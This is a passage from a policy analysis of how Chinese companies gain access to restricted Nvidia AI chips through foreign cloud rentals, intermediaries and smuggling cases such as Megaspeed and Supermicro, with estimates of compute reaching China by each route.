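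ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud, a neocloud founded in Singapore, is better documented, though much of the detail comes from anonymous sources. On March 12, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each holds 72 chips, for a total of 36,000 B200s, or roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while the hardware Aolani was already operating was worth about $100 million. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was funding the expansion, but reported that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani said it followed the export rules, and Nvidia had no objection to the deal.

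Six months later, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia to install 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That total is hard to reconcile with the March report, because it leaves about 26,000 chips outside the new agreement, 10,000 fewer than the report gave for ByteDance alone. The original plan may have shrunk, or the 22,000 may include part of it. Aolani named no customers. According to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), the company has since signed letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, compared with about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. Letters of intent are usually not binding, so most of that capacity is still a plan.

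Tencent's reported deal has the best-documented terms, because Datasection, which owns the chips, is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced a contract in July 2025 for the use of 5,000 B200s in Osaka at $135 million a year for three years. A second contract, in October, was for a cluster in Sydney at $266 million a year. Over three years the two add up to $1.2 billion, the figure Tan gives for Tencent's deal. Two-thirds of that sum was for Australia, though accounts of the deal usually place it in Japan. In December, Datasection switched the Sydney cluster from B200s to the newer B300s and raised the rent to $297 million a year. With the setup fee, the total is now nearly $1.4 billion.

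Datasection has never named the customer, which it calls one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Benzinga (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. Asked about this, Datasection's chief executive said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The customer contracts with Datasection through an intermediary, a small Tokyo company called NowNaw Japan.

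The Osaka price, about $27,000 per chip per year, helps in assessing a disagreement over the size of ByteDance's rental in Norway. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* reported in April 2025 that Nscale, a London company, was using a pending partnership with ByteDance to try to raise about $2.7 billion. GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* reported that the contract was expected to be worth $2 billion, and that ByteDance acknowledged the talks but indicated that the size might be overstated.

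ByteDance seems to have been right. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, based on company filings, that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore had gained access to just over 2,000 chips at Nscale's Norwegian site. At the Osaka price, 2,000 chips would cost $54 million a year, or $270 million over five years. A later expansion could still bring the deal closer to the original figure.

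There are no comparable numbers for Alibaba. The Financial Times, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were leasing computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore-based operators told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20. Tan also thinks both companies relied mainly on Southeast Asian data centers to train their most advanced models. But neither account gives the size of Alibaba's cluster or identifies which models it trained from start to finish. Alibaba plausibly trains abroad, but it is unclear how much of its best work depends on rented chips.

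Tan reports that at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities also sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. They may not have gotten it, and "state-linked" could describe a university as well as a weapons laboratory. Still, the 2009 exception for weapons work depended on what the provider knew, and the provider had little duty to find out who its customer was.

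Tan also questions the scale of such rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to refine an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. This is a fair point about small tenants, but ByteDance's reported plan with Aolani was about 16 times as large.

### Renting compared with owning

Renting usually gets a developer its chips sooner. Datasection announced the Osaka contract in July 2025, and its AI clusters were earning revenue by mid-September, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Building takes longer. DayOne, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues single out for its speed, can build a working data center from nothing in just under 12 months. But a tenant also has to wait if the owner hasn't installed the chips. The Sydney cluster's start slipped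 from March 2026 to July after equipment arrived late.

Renting chips for several years costs much more than buying them. w.media reports that Datasection agreed in May 2026 to pay $325 million for servers containing 5,080 B300s, or about $64,000 per chip. The Sydney customer pays about $29,700 a year for each of roughly 10,000 B300s, so a little over two years' rent would cover the price of the servers. The owner also pays for electricity, the building, the network and staff. The Sydney site needs about 2 kilowatts per chip, which would cost only around $1,750 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that expected to use the chips for five years would almost certainly save money by buying them.

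A Chinese developer usually doesn't have that choice. It can rent a B300, buy a smuggled one, or lawfully buy a weaker chip. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Chinese tenants may therefore accept rents that would make no sense for an American company.

Renting can be less visible to the public than buying. No chips cross the Chinese border, so no customs record shows what the tenant is using, and the owner can agree to keep the tenant's name confidential. The owner can still learn a good deal. Power use alone shows roughly how many chips are busy and for how long. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, though they have the technical ability to do so.

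Encryption protects the tenant's files in transit and in storage, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to process them. Some newer chips have protected modes that reduce this exposure, although the tenant then has to trust an American chip design. The US government can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. That makes it riskier for a Chinese company to rent from Oracle than from Datasection. A company with its own chips in Shanghai would avoid most of these risks, since a foreign agency would have to break into its systems.

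A tenant's greatest weakness is that others can cut off its access to computing power. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia's sales staff had told operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business. Nscale received 73% of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's subsidiary, and Datasection received about 90% of its revenue in the year to March 2026 through NowNaw. A cap like Nvidia's could force such companies to turn away a tenant they want to keep.

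The legal protection is also weak. BIS's May 2026 permission for existing data centers to keep using their chips lasts only "until further notice", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes. In March, Latham & Watkins had suggested that cloud customers plan for losing access. Even if no government or supplier intervenes, the customer can't count on keeping the chips beyond three years, because the option to extend the Osaka and Sydney contracts belongs to Datasection.

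Owning chips doesn't fully secure access to computing power either. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them. But chips in China keep running until they fail, and the US government has no easy way to stop them.

The harm from a cutoff would depend on when it came. A checkpoint holds the weights plus extra data needed to resume training, so for the trillion-weight model it might take up 14 terabytes, which the developer could copy home in about three hours. A developer that did this every day would lose at most a day or so of work to a cutoff during training, provided it could find another cluster. Finding one would be difficult if every owner faced the same new rule. If the cutoff came after training, the developer would lose only the chips for its next model.

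## Shell companies, subsidiaries and resellers

Nvidia or BIS can cut off a Chinese customer only if it knows about that customer. According to premise 2, it often won't, because another firm places the order and takes delivery. Such firms exist, and a few have bought chips worth billions of dollars. But they vary widely in how much they conceal, and in one of the best-documented chains they concealed almost nothing from the other companies involved.

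### Four kinds of intermediary

A seller's duties under US export law depend largely on what the seller knows. BIS's "know your customer" guidance lets a seller rely on a buyer's description of itself unless something looks wrong, such as an order far too large for the buyer's business. If something does look wrong, the seller has to investigate, and it can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. Some requirements apply whatever the seller knows, including the license required for companies with a parent in China. BIS can fine a company that breaks these requirements by mistake, but criminal charges require intent.

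A lawful independent reseller buys chips on its own account and rents them out, or sells them to someone who may legally have them. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes one such reseller, a fund manager who found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. One investor put in $5 million after hearing that they "should move fast before the rules tighten up". The seller of the servers had to make sure that the fund had no Chinese parent and did not plan to ship them on. Until BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, the seller generally didn't have to find out who would rent them.

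When a subsidiary is openly owned, such as ByteDance's in Singapore, a seller can usually identify the parent from company records, so it knows that the headquarters requirement applies. The argument over these companies has been about whether that requirement stayed in force.

A shell company has little business of its own and holds assets or signs contracts for someone else, which is often legal. If its real parent is Chinese, the seller needs the same license as it would for an openly Chinese-owned subsidiary, but the seller may see only a name, an address and a form on which the buyer claims to be the user. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reported the arrest of four men accused of sending chips to China. One company in the case was Janford Realtor, of Florida, which prosecutors said had never taken part in a property deal.

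Smugglers illegally move controlled chips to barred countries or users. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three defendants who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Such an order may look to the seller like an ordinary one from Thailand.

One firm can fit several of these descriptions. Smugglers often buy through shell companies, and a real cloud company could rent out most of its chips and smuggle the rest.

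### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips it used in Indonesia. The chain had four members and began in California, where Nvidia sold the chips to a server maker called Aivres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* reports that Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in mid-2024 for about $100 million.

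| Party | What it did | What it knew | Whether it needed a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sold chips to Aivres | That Aivres built servers for resale; its knowledge of INF Tech is unclear | No, because a sale within the United States is not an export |
| Aivres | Sold the racks to Indosat | Who the user would be, because it had found INF Tech as a customer | Apparently not, for an Indonesian buyer |
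| Indosat | Installed the racks and rented them out | That its tenant was Chinese | No, because renting out computing power was not an export |
| INF Tech | Used the chips over a network | Where the chips were and who owned them | No, because it received no hardware |

Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech. People familiar with the talks also told the Journal that representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder is a professor, were involved. So Aivres and Indosat both knew that the chips were for a Chinese user.

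Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. The main exception concerned military work. BIS had warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a license if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. Nothing reported about INF Tech's work in finance and health suggests the exception applied.

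Aivres is the most questionable link. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. In 2023 the United States put Inspur on the Entity List over alleged work on military supercomputers, which means exporters need a license to supply it. But Aivres is an American company and could keep buying from Nvidia. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times said US sanctions on Aivres would close this channel and reduce Inspur's supply of high-end chips.

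The chips stayed in Jakarta. PC Gamer wrongly described them as having "made their way to China", and the error matters because Indosat could still switch them off.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much less clear. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created it in 2023 by splitting off and renaming its Singapore operation. 7Road had ties to state-backed investors. Over the next three years, the inactive gaming subsidiary became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

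It was difficult to tell who ran the company. Its filings named Alice Huang as managing director only for the first eight months, but she also called herself its chief executive. By October 2025 the director was a Singaporean based in Shanghai.

*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that customers in China had decided to get around US controls with an offshore shell company. Megaspeed satisfied Nvidia in 2023 that it was a proper customer. If Megaspeed was a shell, it was unusual in having a large number of chips in real data centers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes an investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

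That leaves 50,000 chips, more than a third of the total, unaccounted for. Some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI treated the gap as weaker evidence than an indictment, and its model included the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia therefore kept Megaspeed as an eligible customer for at least five months after the investigation began. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce later paused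 its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Justice took over the criminal investigation.

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China and steering chips there through Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, denied that anything was wrong. In an interview reported in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), he said Nvidia had examined where Megaspeed installed its chips and had "counted every one". That is hard to reconcile with his later explanation, reported by Fortune on December 3, that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes. Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Chinese government called the spying allegation a "smear".

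Reports in November put the amounts much higher. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* tied at least $7.5 billion of chips to the two executives' relationship. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reported that 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, were moved into China. But in the earlier count Megaspeed had imported only about 136,000, so the larger figure presumably includes other companies' purchases. The chip types also differ, since Epoch AI thought the missing chips were mostly Blackwells. The 240,000 figure is therefore uncertain.

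The attention helps explain why Washington acted when it did. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after confirming a relationship with Alice Huang. He returned on November 23. Commerce and Justice issued their statement on November 16, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. BIS published its remote-access rule the same day. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had noted that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

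A week later, BIS moved to add seven companies to the Entity List. Six belong to the Megaspeed group. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send any of the seven anything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS will presumptively deny applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

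### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send American servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and senior vice president of the servers' manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) in *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

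The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers, supposedly for its own use. Supermicro delivered them through Taiwan, and Company-1 had them repackaged and sent to China. False documents named Company-1 as the user. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to check in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them a warehouse of non-working replicas, and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

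Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a specific figure only on shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million, though accounts of the case often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did. It estimated that the full $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

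According to the allegations, one of Supermicro's founders knew where the servers were going, but its compliance staff did not. If so, it is hard to say what "the seller" could see, and stricter paperwork would have done little good because insiders were helping to falsify it.

On December 8 prosecutors connected the case to Megaspeed. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, used his companies as a front for orders meant for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say that one of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

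Megaspeed and Company-1 nevertheless appear to be different companies. Epoch AI had concluded this in April because reports named Nvidia and Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. The new charges are compatible with that conclusion, since Megaspeed could have bought some servers openly and obtained others through Shao.

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the indictment as apparently the first official link between Megaspeed and alleged smuggling. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Neither Sun nor Megaspeed itself is among the three defendants in the new indictment. No court has yet tested the allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

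### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

For about a year, some Chinese companies may not have needed to hide their identity. After BIS's May 2025 announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a license. An unsigned paper circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened." In May 2026, BIS published guidance saying that the license requirement had applied since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*).

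A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. If there were 200,000 and all were B200s, they would equal 500,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the DayOne campus in Johor had in October 2026. That would make the gap one of the largest routes. But the count comes from one anonymous source, who did not say what kinds of chips they were.

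Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter. Such a letter binds the company that receives it. Other firms build Nvidia's chips into servers and export them, so Nvidia's answer doesn't show what those firms believed or did. AMD, whose chips also fall under the rules, did not respond to Reuters.

If, as BIS maintains, the requirement never lapsed, every unlicensed shipment to a Chinese subsidiary during that year was illegal, yet BIS let data center operators keep using the chips. An exporter could reply that BIS had moved the requirement into a new rule and then publicly declined to enforce it. BIS probably has the better legal argument, since ceasing to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it. Still, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that a seller who relied on the announcement meant to break the law.

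McGuire welcomed the guidance but objected that it left another gap open, in the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. He said TSMC no longer had to apply extra scrutiny to make sure that advanced chips were not for Chinese shell companies. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a part matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A Chinese company could use an intermediary to have chips made to its own design, instead of renting chips or buying them from Nvidia.

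### Why ownership is hard to trace

The headquarters rule is simple to apply to ByteDance but much harder to apply to Megaspeed, which had its office in Singapore, its origins in a Chinese company and a director in Shanghai. After 7Road split Megaspeed off, a seller could no longer assume that 7Road was its parent. If an individual owns a company, it may have no parent company whose headquarters a seller could look up.

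Joint ownership can make a company's ultimate parent hard to identify even when nobody hides anything. Indosat, which rents computing to INF Tech, is controlled by a joint venture in which Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong each hold about half. Hong Kong counts as China under the chip rules, so it matters which partner has control. Ooredoo reports Indosat as its own subsidiary, which suggests the ultimate parent is in Qatar. A server maker would need a lawyer to be confident of that, and a small change in the shareholding could change the answer.

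A rule can instead set an ownership threshold. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, partly because firms could keep trading through affiliates with different names. The rule would still not have covered a foreign company in which Inspur held only a third. China retaliated with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, according to Tan, though US tariffs also contributed to that decision. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, and BIS suspended its rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* lists a later notice extending a suspension, probably this one.

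A company can also direct an intermediary without owning it, by lending it the money for the chips or promising to rent them all. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed, and the allegations don't depend on his having owned shares in it. Ownership records wouldn't reveal such an arrangement, but bank records might.

Ownership records also have gaps. The public cannot see Singapore's central register of who controls companies, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to tell it who owns them. Investigators can demand documents that a seller cannot, but Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

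The distance between Nvidia and the final user adds to the problem. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". He had an obvious interest in saying this, and Nvidia reportedly sold to Megaspeed directly. But his description fits the INF Tech chain, in which the user was three steps from Nvidia.

### What limits intermediaries

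A frontier developer needs many chips, and large orders attract attention. According to Epoch AI, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Smaller deals may escape notice, but it would take 50 deals of 2,000 H100s each to assemble 100,000. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power. This suggests that smuggling on the scale of a frontier cluster has depended on a few very large buyers, although the list omits undetected cases and so can't prove that small smugglers matter little.

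Those buyers have to explain where the chips are. At the roughly 2 kilowatts per chip of Datasection's Sydney site, Company-1's 80,000 chips would have needed about 160 megawatts, or perhaps somewhat less because many were older models, and a warehouse doesn't have that much power. Prosecutors say Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. A seller might have noticed this by asking for an electricity contract. BIS's May 2025 guidance on diversion listed a data center's failure to show that it had enough power and cooling as a warning sign. Asking for proof of power works only on a buyer that claims to run the chips itself, and once the chips are in China, a foreign seller has no electricity bill to inspect.

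Large clusters also need frequent repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, about once every nine hours. The owner of smuggled chips can't call the manufacturer for help, as a lawful cloud company can, so each smuggled chip is worth less. This favors lawful resellers over smugglers, at least for big training runs.

Prosecutors have become more active. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. Conspiring to violate the export law carries up to 20 years in prison. Other governments can use their own laws, as Singapore did in February 2025 when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use their servers. Epoch AI lists the servers as about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million. But Singapore's prime minister,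 Lawrence Wong, said his government couldn't investigate everything that happened after the chips in the Megaspeed affair left for other countries.

American prosecutors have similar trouble reaching people abroad, such as the two fugitives in the Supermicro case. Selling the chips inside China isn't a crime there, Epoch AI notes, so the buyers have little to fear. Prosecution is also slow. The first arrests came about ten months after $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, which was long enough to install them and finish a 100-day training run.

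## How much computing power reaches China by each route

The $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Premise 3 is that enough compute gets through to train a frontier model. Settling whether this is true also requires figures for how much compute a frontier run needs and how much arrives by other routes. No government has published a full count. Outside researchers estimate that Chinese companies have access to a few million H100-equivalents in total, but some inputs to their estimates are little more than guesses.

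### ChinaTalk's count

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies owned or rented AI chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s in total, with 90% confidence that the true figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Largest parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.5 million H20s, plus A100s, A800s and H800s |
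| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 1.25 million of Huawei's Ascend chips |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Clusters in Southeast Asia |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips are the most reliable, because they come mostly from company filings and Epoch AI's sales data. But the total for Chinese-made chips is based on manufacturers' specifications rather than measured performance. If all of these chips fell as far short of their specifications as DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C did, the total would drop from 904,000 to about 680,000.

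ChinaTalk ran Monte Carlo simulations to estimate smuggled and rented chips. It gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges 200,000 times, and took the middle result. This method shows how uncertainties combine, but it can't make the ranges more accurate. When news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

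The rental figure is even less reliable. Its biggest input is the size of ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, and it includes a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk's estimates for the three routes that bring chips into China add up to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, and an official figure offers a rough check. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics of this kind usually do. The two figures agree fairly well, but the official one equals only about 800,000 H100s if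 it refers to 8-bit operations, and it may miss smuggled chips because their buyers may not report them.

### The demand-side check

A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing China's AI services use, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare notes until both had finished.

The second estimate starts with 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to answer queries, rank videos, analyze surveillance footage and so on. Dividing by 55% to allow for quiet hours and spare capacity gives 431,000 installed chips, and adding 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. The estimate then divides this total by 20%, ChinaTalk's guess at the share of China's whole fleet working at any moment, since other chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve.

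Despite the match, the demand-side calculation supports only a total in the low millions and gives little reason to prefer 2.8 million to 2 million. ChinaTalk considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the percentage used in the last step, which gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already include inference chips waiting for work. Only about 271,000 would be running at a typical moment, including a yearly average of 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million.

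### Smuggled chips

Later in April, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using this median in ChinaTalk's count would raise the total to about 3.05 million.

Epoch AI estimated the flow of diverted chips to China in two ways. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted. It lowered that number to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave about 700,000.

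The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess was 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. But smuggling $2.5 billion of servers isn't much like hiding income, and Epoch AI gave a range of 10% to 80%. The second method avoids that guess, but it depends on how many chips an average seller sells a year, which could be a few hundred or 12,000.

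Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. That assumption accounts for about half of the gap in H100-equivalents. Both estimates build on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, so their overlap isn't strong evidence for either.

### How much China could be renting

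Estimates of rented compute vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which left 16 million. King then subtracted the capacity that cloud companies reserved for American frontier developers, which left 11 million, and sorted through Nvidia's smaller customers, which reduced the total to about 9 million.

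Those 9 million are all the chips available to rent anywhere, so China could use all of them only if every other customer got none. King thought the true number was probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million seems reasonable too, since some tenants surely remain undiscovered. The 9 million figure is almost no guide to what China rents today, but it suggests that the supply of chips wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting several times as much.

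In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast that it would have 8.8 million in 2027. Rented chips would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, accounting for more than 40% of the total increase. The South China Morning Post reported the forecast, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarized it. The institute wants tighter controls on cloud access, and it made the forecast three weeks before BIS restricted remote access.

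### What arrived in 2026

Forecasts of the legal route have been too high. Under one made early in 2026, China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, or 800,000 H100-equivalents. Licensed H200s would supply 60% of this, or around 480,000 chips, and Huawei 25%. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that no H200s had arrived by April. By November, Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

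If that estimate is right, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter would come to $60,000 per chip, far more than an H200 normally costs, so the two figures are hard to compare. Chinese buyers reportedly had to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, so many of the chips may be in other countries. Wherever they are, the legal route has added much less computing power than the forecast implied, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips.

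Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's count puts their share at 52%. If either is right, US enforcement could affect about half of the total, and most of the rest is already in China or comes from Chinese factories.

### Chips made in China

Domestic production is the only route that a foreign government can't close by refusing to license finished chips. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made computing power, by ChinaTalk's count. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

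In its full report, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would still nearly double the stock of Chinese-made computing power in a single year. Feith cited a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or at most about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is newer and includes 750,000 chips that use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which may account for much of the difference.

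Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data can move in and out very quickly. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Processors are less scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

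In late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory. Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, an estimated 430,000 use memory stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 or earlier, another 80,000 use memory smuggled this year, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use slower memory, which Huawei can probably buy from CXMT. Together, the chips with Chinese HBM and those with slower memory provide about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents without depending on foreign memory. Many of Huawei's earlier chips also contained processor dies from TSMC. The domestic route has therefore depended partly on foreign components, though it is becoming more independent.

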